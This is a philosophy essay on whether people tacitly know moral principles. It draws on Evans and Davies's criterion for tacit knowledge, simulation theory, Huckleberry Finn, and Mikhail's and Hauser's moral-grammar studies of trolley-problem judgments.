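Moral verdicts are open to dispute, whereas competent speakers of Evans's language all agree about what "Fa" means, and a theory that gives it another meaning is wrong. A colleague of Ines's might give taking property a weight of 7, so that her scores in that row would be 8, 5, 6, 10 and −2. She would disagree with Ines about those five cases, but her verdicts would have the same structure. The criterion can show that each of them has a principle about property, but it can't show whose weight is right.

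Disagreement can also make pooled evidence misleading. If a hundred people each have a different irregular list, the irregularities may cancel out in the average, which can then look additive even though nobody has any weights. So an investigator has to find the structure in one person at a time.

Names and predicates also never compete, unlike reasons. Evans said so little about how names and predicates combine that Wright could point to an axiom with no matching disposition. In ethics, two people can have the same ten weights and still differ about almost everything because they combine them differently. Suppose that Tomas, who also sits on the panel, uses only the heavier of the two weights in each case. He gives 4 to a lie told for a small gain, where Ines gives 5, and −9 to a lie told to save a life, where she gives −5. On the original grid, their scores differ in all 25 cases, but they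 agree in every case about whether the act was wrong, so a record that showed only "wrong" and "not wrong" would not distinguish them.

The rule of weighing may be the main thing that a good judge knows tacitly. Someone who can't explain her verdicts may still be able to say, as most people could, that lying counts against an act and saving a life counts in favour. But she can't say how much each counts, or what she does when both are present. In that case she knows the contributory principles explicitly, while her weights and her way of combining them are tacit.

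It can be hard to tell whether a person has changed her rule or her weights. Suppose Ines becomes stricter, so that consent, kindness and saving a life each excuse only half as much as before. Fifteen verdicts change, and injuring someone to save a life moves from −2 to 2.5. She may have revised three weights or adopted a rule that halves every excuse. An investigator could ask her about an excuse she has never had to consider, such as acting under threat. If that also excuses only half as much as her earlier verdicts would have suggested, she probably changed the rule.

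It is also possible that nobody can state the rule. W. D. Ross accepted contributory principles but did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. Selim Berker, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, attributed to particularists the stronger view that no finite statement can describe how reasons combine. He objected that this view makes it unclear what it means for a feature to "count in favour" of anything.

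A similar worry arises for tacit knowledge, because without a rule there are no derivations for the causes of Ines's verdicts to match. A finite rule always exists for 25 cases, since someone could write out the results, so the worry is about judges who can go on to new cases without limit. Even for them, a state may count against acts in the weaker sense that removing it would make every verdict it affects milder, although nobody can say in general by how much.

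### Counting against an act and settling the verdict

Philosophers can accept contributory principles without accepting principles that settle verdicts. Crisp and Joseph Raz, as Cullity and Holton note, reject exceptionless principles that settle verdicts, but they hold that if a reason counts for an act in one situation, it does so in every situation.

The weights in the grid correspond to contributory principles. Each rule on the list, and the axiom for the bluff, settles the verdict on its case. A person with the list therefore tacitly knows 25 principles, but they are so narrow that each helps explain only one verdict in the grid.

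Ines's weights also imply that lying to save a life is right. This general statement would settle every case it covers, and she has never given a verdict that conflicts with it. Still, she doesn't tacitly know it as a separate principle, because she has no state that corresponds to it. Her verdict comes from her state for lying, her state for saving a life, and whatever adds them together.

We can compare her with a judge for whom saving a life settles the matter, so that anything done for that purpose scores −5. Suppose someone persuades them both that lying is worse than they had thought, and its weight rises from 4 to 6. Ines's score for lying to save a life goes from −5 to −3, but the other judge's stays at −5. Both still say that the lie was right. So a contributory principle can show up in how strongly a person approves of an act, even when it makes no difference to whether she approves.

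### Judging by imagination

Nadia, another member of the panel, imagines herself in the place of each person affected. She notices how much resentment or gratitude she would feel and turns the balance into a score. Suppose her feelings happen to add up just as Ines's weights do. A single sensitivity to being lied to then shapes all five of her verdicts on lying, and if it faded, all five would become milder. She satisfies the mirror constraint, although she would say she has never used a principle.

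Philosophers of mind have debated a similar problem about how people predict one another's thoughts and actions. Theory theorists hold that we use a tacit psychological theory, while simulation theorists hold that we use our own minds as a model. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a chess player who works out her opponent's next move by imagining what she would decide in that position. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, saw that this contrast might fail on his own account of tacit knowledge. If two episodes of imagining shared a mechanism wherever the corresponding derivations in a psychological theory shared an axiom, the simulator would tacitly know the theory.

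Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, illustrated the threat with a spare heart. Suppose that someone could carry a spare heart and predict what other people's hearts will do by experimenting on it. When she wants to know how climbing three flights of stairs will affect a man's pulse, she puts the spare heart through the equivalent exertion and measures its pulse. The heart's size, layout and muscle each affect a whole class of predictions. If one of these features changed, the predictions that depend on it would change together, just as they would if she revised one axiom of a theory. Heal concluded that, by Davies's criterion, the person has a tacit theory of hearts simply because she has a heart to experiment on.

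Davies's solution was to distinguish two ways of imagining. A simulator who imagines "I believe that it is raining" is thinking about a belief, and a mechanism that takes her from there to "I intend to take an umbrella" may well embody a psychological theory. But she may instead adopt the belief in imagination, by imagining that it is raining. Her thoughts are then about the weather, so the mechanism that connects them doesn't embody a theory about minds. Heal replied that the simulator still begins with a thought about what the other person believes and ends with a thought about what he will do. Tacit knowledge is supposed to explain how she gets from one to the other.

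The same dispute arises over Nadia. She can imagine hearing that her parcel never came without thinking about right and wrong. On Davies's view, the mechanism that turns this imagined news into resentment embodies no moral principle. But Heal's reply seems stronger here, because Nadia starts with a case in which someone lied and ends with a verdict that he acted wrongly. Whatever happens in between, something in her makes lies count against the people who tell them, and it does so in all five cases.

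The threat may be more serious for some kinds of imagining than others. Ravenscroft, in *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, finds little risk that simulating someone's reasoning about what is true requires tacit knowledge of psychological generalisations. He thinks the risk is very great for reasoning about what to do, if such reasoning is Humean, meaning roughly that it depends on desires as well as beliefs. *Simulation, theory and collapse* (2009) denies that the collapse argument refutes even the version of simulationism it targets. Heal noted another limit of her argument, which is that it assumes there is a theory that people could know and that would give the right predictions. The grid has such a theory, because we built the verdicts from it, but there may be none for everything a real judge can do.

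The criterion is not too generous for Evans and Davies's purpose, which was to separate structured understanding from a list, because Nadia's understanding is structured. It would be too generous if we wanted it to separate people who follow rules from people who use their imagination. If wiring that contains no text can give Syst tacit knowledge of a rule about letters, it is hard to see why a sensitivity to lies could not give Nadia tacit knowledge that lying counts against an act. Heal considered avoiding the collapse by requiring a theory to have a sentence-like form, but that would exclude Syst as well. Nadia's case does rule out inferring from structured causes that someone judges by rule and not by imagination.

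To draw that distinction, an investigator has to look beyond the 25 verdicts. One definition of simulation, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the reuse of a mechanism that has another main function. Nadia's sensitivity to lies also makes her angry when someone lies to her. If she lost it, she would become more lenient towards liars and stop minding when they lied to her. Someone whose principle about lying is separate from her own feelings could stop minding being lied to and still rate a lie told for a small gain as a 5.

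This also affects how far we can trust what Nadia tacitly knows. Heal pointed out that a theory embodied in a spare heart seems guaranteed to be true, so long as other hearts are like it. But Nadia is consulting a model of her own resentment, which may be a poor model of what is wrong. Suppose after years of insults she hardly minds humiliation any more, and its weight for her falls from 6 to 1. Her score for a carer who humiliates a frail man in his charge then falls from 9 to 4. She is right about how little she would mind it herself, but that is a bad reason to think the carer did less wrong.

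## Whether a tacit moral principle is known, believed or neither

Nadia's dulled sensitivity to humiliation still counts as tacit knowledge in the Evans and Davies sense, but nobody would ordinarily say that she knows humiliation hardly matters. Evans used the example of a rat to argue that it is a confusion to treat such states even as ordinary beliefs.

### The rat and the poison

If a rat avoids a food that once made it sick, saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to that description, because avoiding the food is all the rat ever does with the supposed belief. A person's belief that a food is poisonous can serve any number of projects, depending on what else she believes and wants. Wright, who retells the argument, notes that such a person might avoid the food, keep it from her family or make sure they eat it. She might also take a little more each day to build up resistance,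 swallow a lot to kill herself, or take a small dose to get out of an obligation. Wright thought we might begin to take the rat's belief seriously if it moved some of the food to an enemy's feeding place, kept its young away from it and slipped some into the experimenter's tea.

Evans put a speaker's axioms about words in the same class as the rat's aversion. Someone who tacitly knows that "a" refers to John uses this only to work out what sentences containing "a" mean. When she uses one of those sentences to inform, lie or joke, she draws on what she knows about the sentence. Wright asked what desire the axiom itself could combine with, and what else she might do with it if she wanted something different, but he found no answer.

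The number of projects a principle serves doesn't by itself settle whether someone knows or believes it. John Campbell pointed out that knowing the plot of *Bleak House* doesn't serve many projects. Wright replied that what a reader does with that knowledge still depends on her other beliefs and desires, which may lead her to tell the truth about the plot, lie or keep quiet.

### States that fall short of belief

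In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) called a state subdoxastic if it helps to cause beliefs without being a belief. One of his examples came from E. H. Hess, who showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why, and they generally couldn't point to any difference. Some state in them had registered the difference in pupil size. A man who believed the pupils were larger, and who also noticed larger earlobes, could conclude that several of her features were larger, but Hess's subjects were unlikely to reach that conclusion from the state they were in.

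Stich argues that beliefs have two features that subdoxastic states lack. A person can normally become aware of what she believes, and she can combine almost any belief with others to reach almost any conclusion. Stored rules of grammar have neither. Suppose a student comes to believe that if a certain rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken. Even if her mind uses that rule whenever she speaks, she won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though she probably would if she believed the rule.

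We can try the same test on Ines. Her scores are higher when the victim is in the wrongdoer's care, but she has never put this into words. Suppose she believes that if being in someone's care makes a lie worse, the co-operative's new handbook is mistaken. She may not draw the conclusion at once, but she can easily think of a nurse lying to a patient, compare this with a stranger telling the same lie, and reject the handbook within a minute. This doesn't prove she believed the principle all along. Stich allowed that directing someone's attention to a matter can cause them to form a new belief, with help from a subdoxastic state they already had.

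Smithies (2019), in a blog post called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that whether a state is a belief depends on awareness, not on its role in inference. He thinks it would be irrational for a student to conclude from a stored rule of syntax that Chomsky is mistaken if she isn't disposed to judge that the rule holds, because she would be relying on something she isn't prepared to judge true. He concludes that the stored rule is not a belief, however freely it takes part in inference. He also thinks it isn't irrational to store a rule of syntax while believing that it is false.

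That seems right about syntax but less obviously right about morals. A panel member who insists that nationality makes no difference, yet always scores a foreigner's offence two points higher, seems inconsistent. Smithies could answer that the inconsistency is between his stated view and his verdicts, all of which are conscious. That is a fair answer, but correcting the verdicts one by one wouldn't stop the inconsistency from recurring, because the state behind them would go on producing more like them.

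Davies also distinguished tacit states from beliefs by the concepts they require. Nobody can believe that a sentence lacks a determiner without having the concept of a determiner, but a speaker without that concept can be in a tacit state that embodies a rule about determiners. Philosophers call the content of such a state nonconceptual, meaning that a theorist needs certain concepts to describe it but the person in the state does not need to have them.

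Ines has the concepts of lying and care, but that doesn't mean her tacit states are made up of them. Evans held that someone who has a concept can use it in any thought that her other concepts allow. Ines can wonder whether her father ever lied, or whether a lie can be funny, but the state that adds 4 to her scores isn't involved in those thoughts. She could lose that state and keep the concept of lying, like someone who still recognises lies but has stopped minding them.

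### One standard in many activities

Suppose Ines's standard about care affects much more than her work on the panel. She would bluff a car dealer, but she won't plan to deceive her father, whom she looks after, about selling his car. She accepts "I was tired" as an excuse from a man who shouted at his brother, but not from one who shouted at his small daughter. She blames her dentist for a fib she would forgive in a plumber. When she misleads her nephew while minding him for a weekend, she feels guilty for days, although she was untroubled by telling his parents the same story.

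Her standard also combines with her other beliefs. She blames the dentist less when she remembers that he had retired by then and was only chatting to her at a party. It could also serve a nasty desire, as in the example of the experimenter's tea. If she wanted to ruin a rival on the panel, she would tell people about the lie he told his ward, not the one he told his insurer.

However, a state that only produced verdicts could have the same effects, because the verdicts are themselves beliefs and can serve any project. Ines thinks of deceiving her father, judges that it would be very wrong and drops the plan. Her principle about care might still serve only to produce such verdicts, just as Evans thought an axiom served only one purpose.

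Better evidence would be Ines using the principle before she has a verdict. For example, if she is told that a woman sold an old man's watch, she might immediately ask whether the woman was looking after him. She could instead have imagined the case both ways and noticed that her verdicts differed, but that explanation is less likely the faster she asks and the stranger the case.

### What knowledge adds to the causes

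Ines may use a principle in all these ways and still not know it, because nobody can know a false principle. A principle about a language is almost certain to be true if all its speakers share it. For example, if they all have states that link "a" to John, then "a" refers to John. Sharing a moral principle doesn't make it true, unless moral standards are correct simply because people hold them. Suppose one of Ines's colleagues judges cases as if lies to foreigners hardly count. Even if a single state explains hundreds of his verdicts, he doesn't know that lies to foreigners hardly count, because they do count.

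A true principle may also come from an unreliable source. Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, discusses Jennifer Hornsby's example of Edmund, whose mother tells him that the ice on the pond is too thin for skating. She thinks it is thick enough and wants to trick him, but it is too thin. Edmund's belief is true by luck, so he doesn't know that the ice is thin. Ines might similarly have learned her principle about care from a mother who thought it was nonsense and taught it to her only to stop her fibbing to her little brother. Her states might be the same if she had learned it from someone wise, so we can't use the mirror constraint to tell the two cases apart.

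We can test for this kind of luck by asking whether the upbringing that gave Ines this principle also gave her other true ones. Asking what she would have thought if the principle had been false is awkward, because many philosophers hold that a basic moral principle, if true, could not have been false.

Ines can be entitled to rely on her principle without being able to defend it, just as she can trust her eyes without a theory of vision. So people's frequent failure to justify their verdicts doesn't show that they lack knowledge. But a person can lose this entitlement. If a friend points out to Nadia that years of insults have dulled her sense of humiliation, she should stop trusting her scores for humiliation until she has checked them against somebody else's.

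### Knowledge that can serve as a reason

Waights Hickman distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that a person cannot state. Implicit knowledge is available to the person as a reason, which she can combine with her other beliefs and desires, whereas tacit knowledge is not available in this way. (Nagel uses "implicit" differently, since on Waights Hickman's account a speaker may fail to recognise a correct statement of what she knows.) The argument relies on the view that a fact can guide someone as a reason only if she knows it.

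Wright imagined small children who learn chess before they can talk, some of whom play well in positions they have never seen. Waights Hickman adds that they would take back illegal moves and stop others from making them. The children can't state the rules, but they move as they do because of the rules, so they know them.

Speakers are similar, according to Waights Hickman. Someone who says "young boys and girls" may pause after "boys" to make clear that the girls are not necessarily young. She uses what she knows about how the words combine, along with a guess about what her listener might think, though she probably couldn't state the rule. If so, Evans was wrong to think that such knowledge never enters a speaker's reasoning.

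Waights Hickman admits that tacit knowledge plays only a limited part in reasoning, but doesn't think the student who fails to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken is a special case. A man may unconsciously believe that women are oversensitive, and so may suspect that a particular woman's complaint is overblown. Yet when his analyst suggests that he has this belief, he doesn't conclude that the analyst is right. Some knowledge also has a narrow use because of its subject matter. A chess player who knows how to force checkmate with two bishops, but can't put it into words, will show that knowledge only when she is playing chess.

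This suggests a test for moral principles. A principle about care concerns how to live with other people, which is a large part of anyone's life, so if Ines can use it as a reason, it should affect far more of what she thinks and does than a rule of grammar would. If it affected her scores on the panel's files but never her own plans or resentments, that would be evidence that it was tacit rather than implicit.

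However, the argument about reasons doesn't carry over to ethics as easily. Suppose Ines won't deceive her father because he depends on her. If she can act only on reasons she knows, she must know that he depends on her, but she needn't know a principle that dependence makes deception worse. A particularist would say that she sees why his dependence matters here and needs nothing more general. For the chess children, the rule is the reason, since a rook can't move diagonally in any game. To show that Ines treats her principle this way, we would need to see her apply it to something more general than a single case. For instance, she might keep rewriting a colleague's draft guidance until it treats a nurse's lie as worse than a stranger's, without being able to say what was wrong with the draft.

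### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, a boy named Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to turn him in. Two armed men ask Huck whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck says the man is white, and afterwards he feels sure he has done wrong.

Nomy Arpaly used the case of Huckleberry Finn in her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. Elizabeth Harman (2007) explains in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* that Arpaly held that people deserve praise when they respond to the features that in fact make an act right. Huck can do this while believing that the act is wrong. Metapsychology's review of the book, also titled *Unprincipled Virtue*, adds that Huck's racist beliefs conflict with his kindness to Jim, so it is unlikely that any explicit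 principle guides him.

Huck might still have a tacit moral principle. According to *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026), he acts from an implicit commitment to the principle of humanity, Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. One lie to two men to protect Jim is weak evidence for this. Huck may have lied out of affection for Jim, and affection might leave him indifferent to the next runaway. An earlier episode in the novel adds a little more evidence. Huck and Jim take a boat belonging to a gang of murderers and leave them on a sinking steamboat. Huck then sends someone to rescue them because he thinks how dreadful it must be, even for murderers. The same concern for people in trouble may have motivated both acts.

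But that concern doesn't produce his moral verdicts. Huck judges that he was wrong to protect Jim, and the mental state that causes this judgment represents Jim as property. The mirror constraint is about the causes of judgments, so it would connect Huck's verdict with the principle about property, not with any principle of humanity. His guilt also fits the principle about property, so guilt can be a poor guide to what moves a person to act. Huck can respond to a good reason for protecting Jim without knowing any principle that makes it a good reason.

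Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, distinguished feelings from moral judgments more sharply. He described a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she gave in to her sympathy, she might well do wrong. Sympathy can lead someone to a moral judgment, but it isn't one, so Huck's sympathy for Jim need not involve any moral knowledge.

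Montmarquet (2012), in *Huck Finn, Aristotle, and Anti-Intellectualism in Moral Psychology*, rejects the claim that Huck deserves praise. Huck may be blameless for lacking the belief that he should help Jim, and so for not acting on it, but this would not make him praiseworthy.

Whether Arpaly's reading is better than Montmarquet's depends partly on what Huck was responding to. If he would have protected Jim just as readily even if there had been a good reason to turn him in, he wasn't responding to the reasons that made his act right. The rescue of the murderers doesn't help decide this, since it is right to save even murderers from drowning. Neither reading settles whether Huck has a tacit principle, because he could deserve praise without one or have one and deserve no praise.

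We might also ask what Huck believes, given that his words and actions conflict. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, uses "intellectualism" for the view that people in this position believe what they say. On that view, Huck believes that he should turn Jim in. Marley-Payne argues against intellectualism, but it doesn't follow that Huck's decency is itself a belief. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, question the common assumption that the unconscious states behind such conflicts have the same structure as conscious judgments. If they are right to doubt it, it may be better to ask what Huck's decency and Ines's standard enable them to do than whether either is a belief.

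### From conformity to explicit knowledge

The conditions below can be applied to any judge, one principle at a time. The examples use Ines's principle that a wrong is worse when the victim is in the wrongdoer's care.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence in Ines's case |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | The judge's verdicts fit the principle. | She gives higher scores when the victim is in the wrongdoer's care. |
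| Tacit knowledge | One internal state helps to cause all the verdicts that fall under the principle. | When she decides that care matters less than she thought, all these scores fall together. |
| Integration | The principle itself combines with the judge's other beliefs and aims. | She asks about care before she reaches a verdict. |
| Implicit knowledge | The principle is true, the judge has it from a reliable source and is entitled to rely on it, and she can use it as a reason. | She had a sound upbringing, has no cause to distrust her scores, and rewrites guidance that ignores care. |
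| Explicit knowledge | The judge knows the principle and can state it when suitably asked. | She says, "It's worse if they depend on you." |

The woman who remembers her grandmother's rulings satisfies only the first condition. The colleague for whom lies to foreigners hardly count may satisfy the first three. But his principle is false, so he can't satisfy the last two, even if he can state it perfectly.

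A judge can also satisfy a later condition without satisfying every earlier one. She may know a true principle explicitly but ignore it whenever she judges a case. Since Waights Hickman makes no claim about how the mind processes what it knows, a judge might also have implicit knowledge of a principle even if no single state corresponds to it. An investigator therefore has to check each condition separately.

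## Moral grammar: the case that people tacitly know moral principles

The best-known argument that people tacitly know moral principles begins with a comparison to grammar. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls compared describing our sense of justice with describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. A linguist looks for principles that sort sentences as the speaker does, and those principles go far beyond any rules the speaker could recite. Rawls expected moral theory to be similar, and he saw no reason to assume that familiar maxims such as "keep your promises" would capture our sense of justice.

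Rawls did not develop the comparison, but others later built a research programme on it. Its central hypothesis, stated in *The Linguistic Analogy* (Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser 2010), is that a small set of implicit rules and structures underlies ordinary moral judgments. In the terms used for Ines's grid, the hypothesis is that people have a structured theory rather than a list.

### From a story to a verdict

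John Mikhail, a legal scholar who wrote his doctoral thesis on Rawls's comparison, worked out a detailed model. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) treats people as intuitive lawyers. In this model, people first form a mental representation of what the agent in a described case did, caused and intended. They then apply deontic rules, which are rules about what is forbidden, permitted or required. The first stage is a large part of the model because the description of a case usually leaves out the facts that the rules depend on.

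Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested a pair of cases that suits the model well. Ned sees a runaway train heading for five men. He can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where a heavy man is standing with his back turned. The train will kill this man, but hitting him will slow it enough for the five to escape. Oscar has the same choice, except that a heavy object behind the man on his side track, rather than the man himself, will slow the train.

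Someone judging Ned's case goes through these steps, none of them consciously:

1. She puts the events in order. Ned throws the switch, the train changes track, it hits the man, it slows down, and the five escape.
2. She links them as causes and effects. The story mentions only "killing the man", so she has to work out that the switch sends the train into him and that the impact kills him.
3. She marks the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, so preventing one is good.
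4. She works out what Ned intends. The story doesn't say, so without evidence of malice she assumes that he is aiming at the good effect. Whatever his plan needs in order to produce that effect is a means, and anything else it causes is a side effect.
5. She classifies what happens to the man. He would not agree to being hit by a train, so it is battery, the lawyers' term for harmful contact without consent.

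In Ned's case the battery is a means, since the train would not slow down if the man weren't there. In Oscar's case it is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well without the man. Neither Ned nor Oscar needs the man to die, but Ned needs the train to hit him, so it matters that Mikhail's rule is about battery and not killing.

Two rules then produce the verdicts. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids causing such contact on purpose or knowingly, so it covers both Ned and Oscar. The principle of double effect makes an exception for an otherwise forbidden act if the agent intends the good effects and not the forbidden part, the good outweighs the bad, and there is no better alternative. Oscar's act meets these conditions, but Ned's does not because he intends the battery as a means. Together the rules work as a hedged principle that battery is wrong unless it is a side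 effect of doing enough good.

### The web study of verdicts and justifications

Between September 2003 and January 2004, about 5,000 visitors to a website called the Moral Sense Test judged cases like these. They came from 120 countries, but most were from English-speaking ones. Besides Ned and Oscar, they read about Denise, who can turn a runaway train away from five people and towards one, and Frank, who can shove a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five. Hauser and colleagues compared only the first case each person saw, so that no answer could depend on an earlier one.

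Among 2,646 people, 89% of those who read about Denise said that she may turn the train, but only 11% of those who read about Frank said that he may shove the man. Double effect is only one possible explanation of this gap. Frank also touches his victim, and he introduces a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. Ned's and Oscar's cases don't differ from each other in either of these ways. Of the 2,612 people who judged one of them first, 72% said Oscar's act was permissible and 56% said Ned's was. The effect size *w* was 0.78 for the first gap and 0.17 for the second, on a scale where 0.1 is usually considered small and 0.5 large.

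The gap between Ned and Oscar is in the direction Mikhail's model predicts. But the model also implies that Ned's act is forbidden, and most people permitted it. So if the principle is absolute, most people don't follow it. The responses fit a contributory principle better, since many people may count using the man against Ned's act but think the five lives outweigh it. The wording might also account for some of the gap. Ned's story includes the words "the heavy object is a man", and readers may simply have recoiled from them.

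Hauser and colleagues found a gap between Denise and Frank in all 36 subgroups large enough to test, and between Ned and Oscar in all 16. They concluded that age, sex, religion and education make surprisingly little difference. That may be too strong for education, since Oscar's lead over Ned was 25 points among the 582 people exposed to moral philosophy and 13 points among the 2,030 who had not been. Some of the first group may have been taught double effect, and so may have known it explicitly.

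The team also asked people who had given different verdicts on a pair to explain the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it based the verdicts on any real difference between the stories, even an irrelevant one such as the agent's sex. Of 597 people who had permitted Denise's act but not Frank's, 267 left the answer blank or added facts to the story, for example that men who walk on railway tracks are reckless. Only 30% of the remaining 330 gave a sufficient explanation (41% of those who had read some moral philosophy and 27% of the others). Many of the rest reported a gut feeling, or appealed to the greater good in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other.

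The cases of Ned and Oscar were harder to study this way, because only 5.8% of the people who saw both in one session judged them differently. So the team wrote to people who had seen just one of the cases and had either forbidden Ned's act or permitted Oscar's. An average of 20 weeks later, 207 of them judged the other case, and a third of these ended up permitting Oscar's act while forbidding Ned's. After the team discarded blank or embellished explanations, 23 were left, of which three were sufficient.

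Three out of 23 is weaker evidence than it looks that people follow double effect without being able to state it, because of how the team chose these people. Anyone in this group who had merely changed their mind about such cases over 20 weeks would look like a follower of double effect and would have no principle to cite. The team could have estimated how common this was by also writing to people who had first permitted Ned's act or forbidden Oscar's, and counting how many ended up with the opposite pattern.

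### Three principles of harm

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, avoided some of these problems by having the same 332 people judge all 32 cases. They rated each case from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), with 4 for permissible. Two cases were attention checks, and the other 30 formed 18 pairs, with some cases used in more than one pair. The two cases in a pair differed in just one feature. For instance, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a boxcar so that his body will stop it. Jeff fails to pull a lever that would prevent the same fall, Frank pushes the man by hand, and Dennis diverts the boxcar and drops the man in its path only as a side effect. Comparing Evan with Jeff, Frank and Dennis isolates action, contact and intention, respectively.

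Afterwards, people explained their verdicts on up to five pairs where they had judged as the relevant principle predicts. The last column of the table gives the share of these explanations that could account for the verdicts. It isn't quite a share of people, since one person could explain several pairs.

| Principle | What it holds | Average gap in ratings over six pairs | Smallest and largest gap | Effect sizes (*d*) | Sufficient explanations |
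|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Harm by action is worse than harm by omission. | 0.89 | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.13 to 0.84 | 81% |
| Intention | Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. | 0.46 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 0.15 to 0.70 | 32% |
| Contact | Harm by touching the victim is worse than harm without touching. | 0.47 | 0.10 to 1.07 | 0.07 to 0.62 | 60% |

(The effect size *d* is the average gap divided by how much the gap varied from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.) The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs; the exception was one of the contact pairs. Of the sufficient explanations, 95% relied on the principle the pair was designed to test.

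When people explained their verdicts on intention pairs, 22% of their explanations said they were unsure how to justify them, compared with 5% for action pairs and 4% for contact pairs. In another 17%, they denied any moral difference between the two scenarios, although they had just rated them differently. With contact pairs, they could often find the principle but didn't like it. One wrote of having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

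### Operative and expressed principles

An operative principle is the one that produces a person's verdicts, and an expressed principle is the one she cites when asked. Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how children's moral thinking develops, judged their progress by the justifications they gave, and so treated the two as the same. The web studies are evidence that the two can differ. If two cases differ in only one feature and people reliably rate one of them worse, something in them must be responding to that feature. If they can't cite it, they probably aren't consciously reasoning from it.

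Citing the action principle does not show that someone used it to reach her two verdicts, because she may have worked out afterwards what could explain them. Cushman and colleagues think that people who cite the contact principle are more likely to have worked it out afterwards, since they would hardly reason consciously from a principle and then reject it a few minutes later. They therefore regard their method as better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

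The fact that people did not state a principle also doesn't show that they could not state it. Participants had only a box on a web page, whereas a patient friend might get a principle out of Ines in ten minutes. Hauser and colleagues considered whether people would do better with a set of principles to choose from, but replied that picking one might only be a way of rationalising a verdict. That is a fair worry, but it would not apply to a friend who asked open questions and offered no principles, and neither study included anything like that. The 32% for intention is best read as the share of explanations in which people stated a suitable principle without help.

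### What a child has to go on

Chomsky argued that children master rules of grammar for which the speech around them provides too little evidence, so some of the structure must be innate. Mikhail makes a parallel argument from what he calls the poverty of the moral stimulus. Most parents can't state the principle of double effect, so they can hardly teach it. Children mostly hear verdicts, such as "you shouldn't have pushed him", which fits a principle against pushing, one against hurting smaller children, and many others. Yet adults in many countries judge harm worse when it is a means than when it is a side effect, which suggests that a child's mind favours some principles over others from the start.

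In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (2008), Hauser, Young and Cushman hold that all humans are endowed with a moral faculty. Drawing on web surveys and on patients with brain damage, they conclude that its principles could not have been learned from explicit teaching. That seems right for the principle of double effect, but it leaves open whether children learn such principles from examples and other people's reactions.

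The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Kim Sterelny think that children build their morality in roughly this way, from general abilities and the culture around them. Prinz stresses how caregivers train a child's emotions, and Sterelny how much adults organise the surroundings in which children learn. On their view, children have rich evidence to learn from. For example, when a child breaks a toy, somebody often asks whether the child did it on purpose.

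Mikhail could reply that this question separates purpose from accident, and Oscar's harm is not an accident, since he knows the train will hit the man. Few adults discuss that kind of harm with a four-year-old. But a child who understands plans at all can already distinguish what a plan needs from what it merely causes, because she has to make this distinction to understand why people do anything. She then only has to learn that harm counts for more when the plan needs it, which is a much smaller task than learning Mikhail's whole system. Ordinary examples might be enough to teach her this.

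In *Moral Nativism*, Rex and Abrantes (2016) weighed the programme against the arguments of Prinz and Sterelny. They found little evidence that moral judgment fits Chomsky's model of principles and parameters, in which everyone is born with the same principles and experience only selects among a few built-in options. But they thought that children learn moral rules so easily that the brain must somehow be prepared to learn them. The dispute has continued, and a central question in it, according to *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (2025), is whether the learning mechanism is specific to morality.

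Evidence from young children is mixed. In *Early ethics*, Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) gave 75 mothers and their children, aged three to six, picture stories in which a rolling ball threatens five children. The table shows how many mothers and children would act to save the five.

| Way of saving the five | Mothers | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the ball towards one child | 83% | 65% |
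| Open a hatch that drops a child into its path | 60% | 55% |
| Push a child off a bridge into its path | 23% | 45% |

The mothers' answers fitted both double effect (redirecting compared with the hatch) and the contact principle (the hatch compared with pushing). The children's answers followed the same order, but the differences were not statistically significant for either principle. The children's choices differed clearly from chance only for redirecting the ball, so they may have been guessing in the other cases. The sample of 75 was also small for detecting small differences.

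These results fit both a principle that children pick up gradually and an innate one that appears late, as adult teeth do. The criterion for tacit knowledge does not depend on which is correct. Syst learned her letter-sound rules from a teacher and still knew them tacitly. Likewise, even if Prinz and Sterelny are right about where double effect comes from, that is no reason to doubt that adults know it.

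### Is morality enough like language?

The psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob raised a broader objection to the comparison. In *Le langage et son acquisition* (2008), a summary of his seminar, Dupoux accepts that moral intuitions have an automatic and inaccessible component with a biological basis, but adds that they interact deeply with a person's beliefs, which depend on her place in society. Grammatical intuitions seem to be different, since a person's politics or religion doesn't make "the boy sleep" sound right to her.

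Mikhail's model can accommodate part of this objection, because beliefs clearly play a role in its first stage. Two people may apply the same rule but disagree about whether a blow after the bell is battery, because they disagree about whether the boxer consents to it. The objection is stronger when a belief changes the rule itself. If a student reads some utilitarian philosophy and comes to think that Ned and Oscar act equally well, her judgment has changed without her learning any new facts about the two cases.

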